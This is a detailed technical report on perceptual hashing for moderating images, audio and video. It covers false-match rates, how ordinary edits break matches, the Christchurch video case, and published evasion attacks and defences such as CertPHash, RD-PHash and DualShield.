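The best-known figure for PhotoDNA is a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion, which the European Commission repeated in a 2023 report. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 report by Farid, PhotoDNA's co-developer, and found no explanation there of how he arrived at it. Microsoft, Farid and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had already set the same rate as a design target in 2008, before PhotoDNA's release.

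The 50 billion in the 2008 requirement refers to images, and the number of false matches would be much higher if it referred to comparisons. If one image in 50 billion matches wrongly, a platform with 100 million uploads a day will have a false match about every 500 days. If one comparison in 50 billion matched wrongly, the same platform, checking each upload against a list of ten million entries, would have 20,000 false matches a day.

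*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) reports that NeuralHash produced three false matches when 100 million photographs were compared with hashes of known child abuse images. A test on another 500,000 pictures, all adult pornography, produced none. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one false match per million photographs and planned to act only after about 30 matches in one account. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at below one in a trillion.

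The one-in-a-trillion figure follows easily if false matches are independent. At Apple's assumed rate, a library of a million photographs would produce one false match on average, and the chance of 30 would be far below one in a trillion. But people often take bursts of nearly identical photographs, and if one matches by accident, the others may too.

Open Privacy, a privacy research group, also objected that nothing was known about the 100 million photographs except that they did not include the pornographic sample. The group pointed out that a general-purpose image hash does not necessarily treat all kinds of pictures alike.

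### Accidental collisions between faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found that NeuralHash does treat faces differently. It gave identical hashes to 12 pairs of different pictures among the unaltered celebrity photographs, whereas earlier researchers had produced NeuralHash collisions on purpose. The first collision appeared after about 70,000 photographs, compared with the roughly 280 trillion expected if the hash's 96 bits were random and independent. Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all of their results.

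An equally large collection of pictures without people produced no false matches with either NeuralHash or PhotoDNA. Portraits are probably more prone to false matches because they share a layout, so their hashes share many bits. In the face hashes, 30 of the 96 bits had the same value more than 65% of the time, while no bit did in the hashes of the other pictures. The bits also tended to vary together. The researchers estimate that NeuralHash separates faces only as well as a random hash of about 31 bits. Heavy blurring removed more of the differences between portraits and raised the number of collisions from 12 to 270.

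Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA misses the 1-in-50-billion target by many orders of magnitude. But their rates are the share of pictures that collide with at least one other picture in the same collection, and that share rises as the collection grows. For example, they estimate that 16% of 100 million face photographs would collide at a PhotoDNA threshold of 175. A platform compares uploads with a list, so it needs the false-match rate per pair of pictures.

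The celebrity collection contains about 20.5 billion pairs, so PhotoDNA's 32 false matches at a threshold of 175 amount to about one in 640 million pairs. At that rate, a list of ten million faces would produce 0.016 false matches per uploaded portrait. At a threshold of 150, there was one false match, or about one in 20 billion pairs. That isn't far from 1 in 50 billion, if that figure refers to pairs, but one false match isn't enough to establish a rate. The collection consists mostly of frontal portraits, so ordinary uploads probably produce false matches less often.

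### Images made from one template or prompt

Synthetic media can combine the problems of the product catalogue and the portraits. Suppose an app lets users put a face on a prisoner in an AI-generated courtroom scene. Someone makes a version with the mayor's face and posts it as news, and a moderator adds its hash to the list. Thousands of other people have used the same template to put themselves in the dock as a joke.

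The courtroom fills most of each picture, so the jokes may all fall within the matching threshold. A stricter threshold would help only if a new face changed the fingerprint more than compression or a small caption does. In a wide shot, a new face may change the fingerprint less, and then any threshold loose enough to match altered copies of the mayor's picture will also match the jokes.

Pictures generated from one prompt usually vary more, because the generator starts from different random noise each time. Some prompts still produce similar compositions, such as a person at a lectern facing the camera. None of the studies above measured false matches between images from one template or prompt, but the catalogue allows an indirect comparison. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran 216 tests with recoloured or remounted versions of listed photographs. SSCD matched 139, the smaller DINOv2 model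 matched 96 and PDQ matched 31. With different photographs of a listed product, no method matched more than 0.7%. This suggests that learned descriptors will produce more false matches than PDQ when images reuse a template, and that new compositions are less of a risk.

Kazempourradi and colleagues suggest that a service store all variants of a design under one entry if it wants to know whether two pictures show the same artwork. This would suit a platform that had banned every version of the courtroom template. If only the mayor's version breaks a rule, the platform has to treat a match as a candidate and check whose face is in the dock.

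### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce false matches is to shorten the list. Halving the number of entries roughly halves the expected false matches, so a platform benefits from deleting entries that no longer serve a purpose. However, old fakes can then return unnoticed.

Stricter thresholds reduce detection by an amount that depends on the fingerprint. When Kazempourradi and colleagues lowered the permitted false-match rate per pair from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, with near-copies removed, SSCD's detection rate fell only from 71.2% to 69.7%, while the smaller DINOv2 model's fell from 61.2% to 57.1%. The 64-bit pHash could not meet the stricter limit at any setting, because different pictures too often had identical hashes.

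A platform can also require several matches from one account before it acts, as Apple planned to. This suits a search for people who hoard prohibited images, but it would do little against the fake mayor video, which thousands of accounts might each post once. For video, a platform can require many matching frames, but if one frame of a static shot matches by accident, the rest probably will too.

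Human review catches most of the errors that a person can see, but it is slow and expensive. If a moderator needs 30 seconds per match, 100,000 false matches a day take 833 hours to review. The moderator may also need the original for comparison, which a list that stores only fingerprints doesn't contain. Review may also expose a wrongly matched user's private pictures to a stranger.

Review can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a false-positive rate of 0.12% that Meta reported for 2024 after appeals. A rate based on appeals leaves out people who were wrongly matched but never appealed.

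Young and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that fingerprinting cannot confirm a file's origin with high confidence and is costly to run at scale, but that it helps investigators who examine files by hand in high-risk cases. Moderation can tolerate more error than confirming a file's origin can, particularly when the consequence is a label that the platform can quickly remove. A platform could therefore apply labels automatically to very close matches and send looser ones to a moderator.

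## Which ordinary edits break a match in images, video and audio

A threshold strict enough to keep false matches rare must still match the ordinary copies people make. People crop pictures to fit a phone, take screenshots because an app has no download button, and speed up songs to suit a dance, all without trying to evade detection. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how many such copies each fingerprint matches, in the same October 2026 benchmark that showed how near-copies affect false matches.

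### How the benchmark counted a detection

The researchers put originals on a list, used software to make edited versions of each, and searched the list for a match to every version, including the unedited file. A copy counted as detected only if the right original scored higher than every other entry and passed the threshold.

| | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals edited | 2,000 | 1,000 | 120 |
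| Entries in the list | 98,985 | 6,350 | 443 |
| Kinds of edit | 35 | 20 | 24 |
| Material | product photographs | 30-second music clips and recorded speech | five-second clips, nearly all from four films |
| False matches allowed | one in ten million comparisons | 1% of unlisted recordings | 1% of unlisted clips |

The audio and video collections were too small to support a limit of one false match in ten million comparisons, so the researchers used a looser one.

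For single edits, such as one particular crop, the researchers mostly report how often the right original ranked first, with no threshold. A platform can't act on ranking alone, because some entry always ranks first, even when the upload's original isn't on the list. No threshold can produce a detection rate higher than the first-place rate.

### Images

| Method | Detection rate | Original ranked first |
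|---|---|---|
| Winner of the Image Similarity Challenge | 75.5% | 91.9% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 92.9% |
| DINOv2 (larger version) | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2 (smaller version) | 61.2% | 87.7% |
| PDQ with mirrored and turned versions | 54.6% | 62.3% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 57.9% |
| ISCC image code, 64 bits | 42.7% | 55.8% |
| DINOHash | 23.7% | 76.9% |

PDQ missed about half of the copies overall, but its miss rate varied with the kind of edit. Compression, resizing and changes of brightness or colour barely affected any of the methods. The older police test by Dalins and colleagues had similar results. They converted 225,887 images to randomly chosen file formats, and 99.96% of the copies stayed within PDQ's matching threshold. In about 95% of cases the hash did not change. Compression mostly removes fine detail, which PDQ ignores. Resizing caused problems only for small preview thumbnails, which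 may contain fewer pixels than the 64 by 64 cells PDQ needs to fill.

Cropping harms hash matching far more. After a crop that removed about half the picture's area, PDQ never ranked the original first, and the ISCC code did so 12% of the time. The smaller DINOv2 model ranked it first 91% of the time and SSCD 98%. Cropping moves the light and dark areas that PDQ measures, whereas the training data for learned descriptors such as DINOv2 and SSCD included cropped copies.

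Rotation has much the same effect. When the researchers tilted pictures by 15 degrees, PDQ never ranked the original first, because a vertical edge becomes slanted and adds to different waves. PDQ's extra hashes catch the mirrored and quarter-turned copies they were made for and raise overall detection by five percentage points, but they do not help with a tilt. The extra hashes added few false matches in the 2026 benchmark, though Dalins and colleagues had worried that they would add more. At thresholds meant to allow 1% false matches, 1.1% of unlisted pictures matched with the extra hashes and 1.0% without them.

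A hash designed to withstand one edit can be weaker against another. The ISCC code trims plain borders before hashing a picture. It was the only hash to recognise pictures with added padding, and it recognised all of them. However, it shrinks pictures to 32 by 32 cells, while PDQ uses 64 by 64. When given pictures with added random noise, ISCC ranked the original first only 52% of the time, while PDQ did so every time.

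Small text and logos disrupt matching less than large ones. Dalins and colleagues wrote a word across the top corner of each picture, and most hashes changed by fewer than 10 bits. They also put an opaque, colourful police logo in the bottom corner, scaled to a quarter of the picture's shorter side, and PDQ missed just over half of those copies. They regard the logo as an extreme case, but a news channel or meme page may well add one that is just as conspicuous.

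Screenshots were among the hardest copies for every method to match. When Kazempourradi and colleagues placed a picture inside a screenshot template, the best method ranked the original first 18% of the time, and the hashes never did. When they laid the picture at half size over another photograph, the best method reached 58% and the hashes again scored zero. A single fingerprint describes the whole image, and most of that image is now app buttons or the other photograph. A platform that lists a fake picture of the mayor could therefore miss most screenshots of posts containing it, unless a moderator also lists a screenshot.

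#### What the rankings depend on

The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested the methods on pictures from the Image Similarity Challenge, using average precision, which summarizes performance across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. SSCD scored 0.795 and the smaller DINOv2 model 0.444, compared with 0.763 and 0.703 on the product photographs. SSCD's developers trained it on challenge data, using the same editing software that produced the challenge's test copies, so published scores on those pictures exaggerate its lead.

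How robust DINOHash appears depends heavily on the measure used. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), who developed it, reported in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* that it preserved more bits after edits than earlier hashes and watermarks did. They calculated its false-match rate by assuming that each bit was independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Kazempourradi and colleagues set the threshold using real pictures and found a detection rate of 23.7%, although DINOHash ranked the original first more than three times as often as it detected a match. Hashes of real pictures are more alike than random bits would be, so under a strict limit on false matches, edits can change only a few bits of a 96-bit hash before the match is lost.

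#### Edits to part of a picture

Synthetic media often differ from a real picture in one region, such as a face or a sign. Kazempourradi and colleagues made 6,000 such pictures by pasting, erasing, recolouring or relabelling part of a listed photograph. SSCD ranked the original first for 97.9% of them and PDQ for 74.6%. With the threshold applied, SSCD detected 99% of the pictures when the edit covered 1% of the area, but only 33% when it covered a quarter.

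A fingerprint this tolerant will also match a listed fake to the genuine photograph behind it, as with the two mayor videos. If the platform has kept the listed file, software can line up the two pictures and mark where they differ. In the benchmark, a simple comparison of slightly blurred pixels worked best overall. It scored 0.93 for replaced text, where 1 means a perfectly outlined edit, but only 0.56 where a neural network had filled in the region, because a good fill of a plain background changes few pixels. The comparison also works only if the software has already found the right original.

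### Audio

The audio test covered five kinds of fingerprint. NMFP, a neural fingerprint, gives each second of music its own descriptor. Chromaprint records the balance between musical notes, and the ISCC audio code condenses a whole file's Chromaprint into one short code. Audfprint uses landmarks, the pairs of spectral peaks described earlier. CLAP is a general-purpose network whose descriptor reflects what a recording sounds like, much as DINOv2's reflects what a picture shows.

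| Method | Detection rate, all edits | Ten-second music excerpt | Simulated re-recording | Raised pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMFP | 86.2% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Chromaprint | 70.4% | 100% | 45% | 1% |
| audfprint | 66.0% | 98% | 85% | 7% |
| ISCC audio code, 256 bits | 45.4% | 56% | 34% | 1% |
| CLAP | 38.6% | 96% | 23% | 91% |

The last three columns show how often each system ranked the original first. NMFP's lead may be overstated, because its developers trained it on music from the archive that supplied the test tracks, and Kazempourradi and colleagues could not exclude the training tracks. It is also unclear whether Chromaprint or audfprint performs better. The 95% interval for audfprint's detection rate (53% to 74%) contains Chromaprint's entire interval, and audfprint ranked the original first more often.

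Compression, resampling and moderate noise did little harm to methods that recognise a particular recording, and excerpting did little harm to those that align two recordings in time. Given a five-second excerpt from a 30-second track, Chromaprint and NMFP still ranked the right track first every time, and audfprint did so 92% of the time. The ISCC code did so only 10% of the time, because it describes the whole track and an excerpt has different overall content. On ten-second excerpts, it scored 88% for speech and 56% for music. The speech files could be as short as eight seconds, so a ten-second excerpt probably contained most of the recording.

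When the researchers mixed in other music at the same volume, audfprint still ranked the right recording first 88% of the time, compared with only 27% for Chromaprint. Many of the original peaks that audfprint uses stand out above the added music, but the added notes change the balance that Chromaprint measures. NMFP ranked the right recording first 91% of the time, but only about half as often in an earlier run with different background music.

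Pitch and speed changes defeat every method in the table that identifies a recording. Raising the pitch changes the frequencies in every landmark, and in Chromaprint it moves each note's energy into a different note's slot. *A local fingerprinting approach for audio copy detection* (Malekesmaeili and Ward, 2013) notes that users of sharing sites fairly often alter a song's pitch or tempo before posting it. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) mentions "nightcore" (sped-up songs) and people who change a track's speed to fit a TikTok video.

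Audio fingerprints can be designed to avoid this weakness. If a chart of frequency over time gives every octave the same height, raising the pitch slides the whole pattern upwards without changing its shape. Malekesmaeili and Ward built a fingerprint on this idea and let its time scale vary so that it could also handle tempo changes. They found that folding all octaves into one, as Chromaprint does, made the chart more robust but let different songs look alike, so they settled on four octaves. Dugelay and colleagues used the same property in a detector for AI-generated music, which can also estimate how much a track has been sped up. Their detector looks for traces of the generator and doesn't recognise copies.

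CLAP already tolerates a raised pitch, but it would be a poor substitute. It failed when other music played at equal volume, and with loud noise it ranked the correct recording first only 17% of the time. Its descriptor also reflects the general character of the sound, so it is less suited to distinguishing recordings of the same kind.

### Video

| Method | Detection rate | Unlisted clips wrongly matched | Large crop | Screen recording | Picture-in-picture |
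|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCC video code, 256 bits | 65.2% | 6.8% | 11% | 96% | 1% |
| TMK+PDQF | 63.1% | 6.6% | 2% | 99% | 0% |
| vPDQ | 57.7% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv2, frames averaged | 54.7% | 3.2% | 92% | 95% | 20% |
| SSCD, frames averaged | 54.3% | 3.6% | 98% | 99% | 11% |
| SSCD, frame by frame | 50.2% | 3.2% | 92% | 98% | 7% |
| DINOv2, frame by frame | 43.7% | 6.2% | 59% | 82% | 13% |

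The three columns for single edits again show first-place rates. The learned descriptors did well in those columns and poorly in the first column. On average across all edits, SSCD's averaged version ranked the right clip first 95.8% of the time but detected only 54.3% of copies. Clips from one film share characters and colours, so their averaged descriptors are similar, and the researchers needed a very strict threshold to keep them apart. On a more varied list, the learned descriptors might detect many more copies. Their averaged versions have wide intervals for this reason, from 52% to 78% for SSCD.

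The video results for crops follow from the image results because vPDQ and TMK+PDQF both rely on PDQ's measurements of each frame. Flips and rotations also prevented matches for every method except the learned descriptors.

On screen recordings, TMK+PDQF ranked the right clip first 99% of the time and vPDQ never did, probably because vPDQ applies a cut-off to each frame. If the recording shifts every frame's hash just past that cut-off, no frame matches and the clip scores zero. TMK+PDQF keeps PDQ's wave strengths as ordinary numbers and compares their averages, so a modest change in every frame lowers the score only slightly.

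TMK+PDQF also matched all 30 clips in a separate test at double speed, because dropping frames leaves the rest unchanged. It did less well when half of a clip was inserted into another, ranking the original first 58% of the time, compared with 34% for vPDQ and 96% for averaged DINOv2 descriptors. Those inserts made up at least a third of the finished video, far more than ten seconds of the mayor in a half-hour compilation. Frame-by-frame matching is better suited to such short excerpts. In the benchmark it also located every excerpt to within a second, so a moderator would know where to look.

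Every fingerprint tested failed on picture-in-picture edits, as did a watermark embedded beforehand. The best method ranked the right clip first only one time in five. This matters because, according to *Contrastive learning for video reuse detection* (2026), remixes and reaction videos have become popular on many platforms, some of which provide features for making them. The paper describes comparing patches of the frame, rather than the whole frame, as a key part of recognising such overlays. *VSCD* (2026) cites a 2024 method that adds a descriptor for a region to each frame's descriptor, so that a small copied area can still match. Extra descriptors take up space and give unrelated videos more chances to match, so a platform would need to recalibrate its matching thresholds.

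### Why the percentages cannot be ranked across media

The best results are 75.5% for images, 86.2% for audio and 65.2% for video. These figures measure different things, so the higher audio figure doesn't mean that audio matching works best.

Each figure is an average over a list of edits that the researchers chose, with every edit counting equally. The image list contains many crops, rotations and overlays, while the audio list contains several kinds of compression and noise. PDQ would detect about 90% of the copies on a platform if nine in ten were recompressed pictures and the rest were screenshots, but about 10% if those proportions were reversed. A platform can only estimate its own detection rate if it knows how its users change files.

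The thresholds differ too, even where they look alike. Dividing the permitted 1% by the length of the list gives the approximate rate of false matches per comparison:

- for audio, 1% over 6,350 entries is about one in 635,000
- for video, 1% over 443 entries is about one in 44,000

The image limit of one in ten million is more than 200 times stricter than the video limit, and the video thresholds were even looser than their limit, as the second column of the video table shows. At those rates, a list of 10,000 videos would produce about one false match per unlisted upload on average. The film clips are unusually alike, so a real platform would probably get fewer false matches. It would still need stricter thresholds, so it would detect fewer copies than the table suggests.

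The number of originals also limits what the figures can show. Copies of one clip tend to succeed or fail together, so 3,000 edited and unedited videos made from 120 clips are far less informative than 3,000 separate videos. The video thresholds were based on only 20 clips, so the true false-match rate could be as high as 17% for some methods. Even within the video table, TMK+PDQF's higher detection rate is not enough to rank it above vPDQ, because its threshold falsely matched twice as many unlisted clips.

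### What people did to the Christchurch video

Ordinary sharing can produce many versions of a video. In 2019, Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the New Zealand attack video. Of the 1.5 million copies it removed in the first day, about 300,000 had got past the check at upload. Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, blamed the number of variants.

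Some people edited the video to defeat the matching software. A broader group unintentionally made it harder to match. They filmed television broadcasts with their phones, filmed computer screens or made screen recordings, and websites cut the footage into new formats. Many later copies seem to have come from one screen recording, because they show its browser bookmarks toolbar. Once a platform adds such a recording to its hash list, it can find recompressed copies of that version as easily as copies of the original. But this makes the list longer, and 800 entries for one event create 800 times as many chances of a false match as one entry would.

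Facebook used the soundtrack to look for copies whose pictures had changed too much to match. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, wrote that screen recordings were among the harder variants to detect and that the company had added audio technology to find them. Rosen described that technology as experimental. Neither says how many copies it caught.

The 80% blocked at upload is not a detection rate, because it leaves out any copies Facebook had not found, and the company was adding variants to its list throughout the day. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, Facebook later counted 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, but that total includes more than copies of the video, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate either.

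### Which track needs a fingerprint

The Christchurch footage was genuine, and a match on either the picture or the sound meant an upload contained it. In synthetic media, one track may be fake and the other real. People also separate the two tracks after a platform has judged the original. The table applies the results above to copies of the fabricated mayor video, assuming the forger replaced the whole soundtrack.

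| Copy of the listed fake | Picture fingerprint | Sound fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles added | probably matches | matches |
| Speech dubbed into another language | matches | probably misses |
| Fake speech played over new pictures | misses | matches |
| Fake's pictures with music in place of speech | matches | misses |
| Filmed from a screen | depends on the method | depends on the method |
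| Shown in a corner of a reaction video | misses | often matches |
| Sped up, raising the pitch | matches with TMK+PDQF | misses |

A platform that relies on vPDQ or TMK+PDQF alone will miss a cloned voice reused over a slideshow, and one that fingerprints only the sound will miss dubbed copies. Fingerprinting both tracks finds more copies, but the platform also has to know what a match on each track means.

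That depends on where the fabrication is. In the mayor video, the false announcement is in the audio, and the pictures come almost entirely from a genuine recording, so an audio match is good evidence that an upload contains the fake. If only the pictures match, the upload might be a dubbed copy of the fake, a copy with music, or the real speech. The platform could send such matches to a moderator, or also compare the upload with the genuine recording's soundtrack.

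In other fakes, only the pictures are synthetic. Suppose someone posts an AI-generated video of a flooded city, set to a hit song. If the platform lists the soundtrack and acts on any match, it will also label unrelated videos that use the song. It should list only the pictures, or at least record that the moderator's verdict did not concern the sound. If both tracks are fake, as in a fully generated clip of a mayor speaking, a match on either can justify the same label, provided that the matching part is long enough to include what the moderator objected to.

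Dubbing causes a further problem because matching the pictures does not check the new words. A dubbed copy may translate the mayor's false announcement faithfully or turn it into a parody. Subtitles can also change the message while both fingerprints still match. A label that reads only "altered with AI" would be true of all these versions, but removing them all for election falsehoods might not be justified.

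Searching both tracks also produces more false matches. If each search wrongly matches 1% of unlisted uploads, together they may wrongly match almost 2%. The gain in detection is harder to predict. If the picture and sound fingerprints each found 60% of copies, and their failures were unrelated, together they would find 84%. But filming a screen with a phone degrades both picture and sound, so some failures will coincide. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested pictures and sound on separate collections, so their results don't show how often both fingerprints fail on the same copy.

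## Deliberate evasion and the defences against it

Some people who changed the Christchurch video meant to defeat Facebook's software, though most did not. Evasion means altering a copy on purpose so that it no longer matches. An evader can use the crops and pitch changes that already cause missed copies, but these are easy to see or hear. Researchers worry more about changes calculated for a particular fingerprint, which alter the fingerprint as much as possible while altering the picture as little as possible. The result is often a faint pattern that nobody notices.

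### How much the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the inner workings of the fingerprint method, including the weights of any neural network, and usually the matching threshold. A black-box attacker sees at most the method's inputs and outputs.

Attacks described as "black-box" give the attacker very different amounts of information. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested three image hashes in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, and their attacker received the full hash of every picture submitted. In *Double Down on Defense*, by Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), the attacker received a score for how close each picture was to the listed one. Someone posting on a platform usually learns only whether the post stays up. An attacker can also design a change against a different fingerprinting method and hope that it works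 on the target too, which researchers call transfer.

Anyone can study published methods such as PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2, while PhotoDNA is proprietary. Outsiders extracted Apple's NeuralHash, but Madden and colleagues note that Apple has since changed the algorithm and kept the new version confidential.

### What laboratory tests have found

Struppek and colleagues tested NeuralHash in 2021, soon after its extraction. With full access to the network, they could break the match with changes too small to see. This showed that a hash built to tolerate ordinary edits can still fail against edits designed to defeat it.

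Madden and colleagues considered white-box tests unrealistic for proprietary systems, so they ran black-box tests on 100 photographs. They limited how far the attacker could distort a picture and how many times it could query the software. Their best attack worked against PhotoDNA on 92% of pictures, against NeuralHash on 28% and against PDQ on 1%. They concluded that all three hashes were notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the PhotoDNA result.

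The PDQ figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because Madden and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash bits, or 77 of PDQ's 256. A platform using the recommended threshold loses the match once 32 bits change. They also cite earlier work in which attacks evaded PDQ for 73% of images, but with up to 1,600 times as many queries.

In 2019, Saadatpanah and colleagues altered music to defeat their own version of a published audio fingerprint. The altered music also evaded two deployed services whose workings they did not know, the music recogniser AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID. They presented this as a proof of concept.

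The most recent comparison is an October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, which included attacks on 100 listed product photographs. White-box changes too small to see defeated every learned image descriptor they attacked, for every photograph. PDQ was more resistant, but between 22% and 97% of the photographs no longer matched, depending on how large a change they allowed.

Changes were much less reliable against systems they weren't designed for. Those designed against DINOv2, SSCD and CLIP together also worked on the other versions of DINOv2 tested, but they worked on only 10% of photographs against the winner of the Image Similarity Challenge and on none against PDQ. The ISCC image code lost about half of its matches, because faint changes to a white background can affect how it trims borders. The loss would probably be smaller for pictures without plain white backgrounds.

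The results for sound and video were similar. White-box changes defeated CLAP, the general-purpose audio descriptor, on all 60 tracks, but Chromaprint still matched every altered track. Such changes also defeated the learned video descriptors on all 30 clips, but did not defeat vPDQ, TMK+PDQF or the ISCC video codes on any of them. The video thresholds were loose, however. The methods that withstood these changes fail when pitch is raised or frames are cropped, so an attacker would not need a calculated change to defeat them.

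These results suggest that a platform could benefit from running two unrelated fingerprints, because an attacker who knew about only one would often fail to evade the other. However, the second search would add its own false matches, and an attacker who knew about both could design a change to evade both.

### "Evasion is possible, so matching is useless"

This argument needs four premises:

1. For every fingerprint, some change breaks the match and leaves the content recognisable.
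2. People who want to re-upload a listed file can find such a change.
3. Enough of them will do so for most copies to get through.
4. A system that lets those copies through is not worth running.

The tests above strongly support the claim that such changes exist. No fingerprint in the 2026 benchmark withstood both calculated changes and ordinary edits.

Uploaders have more trouble finding changes that evade a match when the method is secret and they see only that a post has disappeared. A platform can also suspend an account that keeps submitting slightly different versions of a banned picture. But secrets leak, as NeuralHash's did, and a secret fingerprint may behave much like a public one. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested a DINOv2 hash scrambled with a secret key, white-box changes defeated it as easily as the unscrambled version. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the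 false-match rate, as with the unexplained figure for PhotoDNA.

Most uploaders lack the skill to calculate a change that evades matching, though one skilled person could do it for them. If that person posts a single altered file and thousands of people share it, the platform needs to add only one hash to its list. A program that gave each user a differently altered file would be harder to deal with, because every version might need its own hash.

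The least certain part of the argument is how many people would try to evade hash-matching. The tests above all measured how often attacks succeed, not how often people attempt them on real platforms. Facebook did not report how many people edited the Christchurch video to defeat its software. The share of copies that are deliberately disguised greatly affects how many the software finds. If it finds 70% of undisguised copies and no disguised ones, it will find 66.5% of all copies when 5% are disguised, but only 14% when 80% are.

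Whether the last premise holds depends on the harm. For the fabricated mayor video, catching two-thirds of the copies on the day before the election would greatly reduce its audience. A person whose former partner keeps reposting an intimate deepfake faces one determined uploader, so software that catches everyone else may not help much. Evasion also makes enforcement uneven, since only people who share a banned file without disguising it lose their posts.

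The argument is therefore wrong in general, but it can hold where a few persistent people cause most of the harm. Defences against evasion matter most in those cases.

### Training a network to resist

In adversarial training, the most direct defence, developers attack their own network during training and teach it to give the altered picture the original hash. Singhi, Gupta and Struppek (2025) trained DINOHash this way and described it as resistant to adversarial attack. In later tests by Sun and colleagues, white-box attackers evaded DINOHash every time and black-box attackers 15.6% of the time. The tests allowed heavy distortion, but they still illustrate the weakness of adversarial training, which prepares a network only for attacks like those its developers tried.

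In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead calculated a limit on what any attack could do. They trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then used formal verification, which mathematically checks every possible change up to a given size.

They explain the idea with a toy network of three layers. The layers multiply their input by 2, 3 and 4, and the first two replace any negative result with zero. If an attacker can move the input anywhere between −1 and 2, the first layer gives a value between −2 and 4, which becomes 0 to 4 after negative results are replaced. The value then lies between 0 and 12 after the second layer and between 0 and 48 after the third. No attack within that input range can push the output outside 0 to 48.

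In a real network, the calculated ranges usually widen with each layer until they are too broad to prove anything, so Yang and colleagues penalised wide ranges during training. They also penalised giving different pictures similar hashes, because a network could otherwise become impossible to evade by giving every picture the same hash. After training, the software checks whether the most distant hash in a picture's range is still within the matching threshold. If it is, no change of the stated size can break the match.

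Yang and colleagues proved this for all 10,000 photographs they tested, when an attacker could move each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. With a network that had received only adversarial training, they could prove it for 0.01% of pictures. Evasion may still have been hard for the other pictures, but the check could not rule it out. They also ran real attacks using a kind of change that the guarantee did not cover, which worked on 89% of pictures with an unprotected network, 69% with adversarial training and 1% with CertPHash. Training CertPHash took about five times as long as training an unprotected network, but computing a hash took no longer.

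The guarantee is less useful to a platform than it looks from these figures. Yang and colleagues first shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, and they counted two PDQ hashes as a match if the hashes differed by up to 90 bits, compared with the usual 31. Even if hash bits were random, about one unrelated pair in a million would fall within 90 bits, so an upload would match about ten entries in a list of ten million by accident.

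Sun and colleagues later found a more serious problem, which is that CertPHash can match unrelated pictures. They compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures, allowing 20% of the bits to differ. The PhotoDNA version matched 5.9% of the pairs, and the PDQ version matched all of them. Yang and colleagues had used the PhotoDNA version for their main tests on photographs and the PDQ version on handwritten digits, so their results did not show that the PDQ version could tell photographs apart.

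In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues found a likely reason. They measured how evenly each hash bit splits between 0 and 1 across 1,000 pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. PDQ scored 1.00, while two PDQ versions of CertPHash scored 0.50 and 0.43. A bit that scores 0.50 has the same value in about 89% of pictures, so it does little to distinguish them.

### Strengthening PDQ's weakest bits

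RD-PHash is a smaller fix for hashes that, like PDQ, turn wave strengths into bits. Jiang and colleagues found that a few of these strengths are very large while most are close to the median, so an attacker can flip many bits without changing the picture much.

Their remedy replaces each wave strength with a weighted mixture of all of them, using random weights that the developers choose once and then keep. This spreads the large values across the mixtures but leaves the sum of the squares unchanged. For example, suppose two strengths are 10 and 1, and the cut-off is 0. The smaller needs to fall by only slightly more than 1 to flip its bit. Dividing the sum and the difference of the two by √2 gives about 7.8 and 6.4. The squares still add up to 101, but neither value is now close to the cut-off.

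In tests on 400 real and AI-generated pictures, this change reduced the number of bits an attacker could flip by up to 71%, even when the attacker knew the weights. The bits still split almost evenly between 0s and 1s, and the change takes fewer than ten lines of code. However, Jiang and colleagues counted flipped bits, not how many copies escaped matching. If an attack that used to flip 100 of PDQ's bits now flips 29, the copy is matched, but if it flips 40, the copy still escapes.

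Adopting it would also mean rebuilding hash lists. A stored PDQ hash does not contain the wave strengths needed to calculate the new hash, so a platform would need the original pictures. Its new hashes would also not match lists from partners that still used ordinary PDQ.

### DualShield

DualShield, a defence Sun and colleagues released in August 2026, works with an existing learned fingerprint without retraining it. One part is used when somebody publishes a picture, and the other when somebody uploads a possible copy.

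The publication step is called hardening. Before the owner releases a picture, software adds a faint pattern that makes slightly altered copies match it more reliably while keeping unrelated pictures from matching. The platform lists the hardened version, which is the only one an attacker can download.

At the upload step, the software uses randomised comparison. It adds slight random noise to both the listed picture and the upload, checks whether they match, repeats this 100 times with fresh noise, and takes the majority result. An attacker may find a change that defeats one exact comparison, but finding one that defeats most of a hundred random ones is much harder.

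Sun and colleagues tested eight fingerprinting methods on 300 pictures, including some made by an AI image generator. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three sizes of change, and how often the software missed copies with mild, ordinary edits.

| Fingerprint | White-box success, before → after | Black-box success, before → after | Ordinary edits missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
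| NeuralHash | 100% → 20.6% | 35.2% → 4.4% | 0% → 7.7% |
| DINOHash | 100% → 14.0% | 15.6% → 0% | 0.5% → 2.8% |
| HybridHash | 100% → 1.0% | 22.0% → 0% | 0% → 0.5% |
| SSCD | 100% → 3.3% | 73.1% → 5.9% | 0.5% → 23.6% |
| SimDINO | 100% → 43.7% | 16.6% → 0% | 0.1% → 8.9% |
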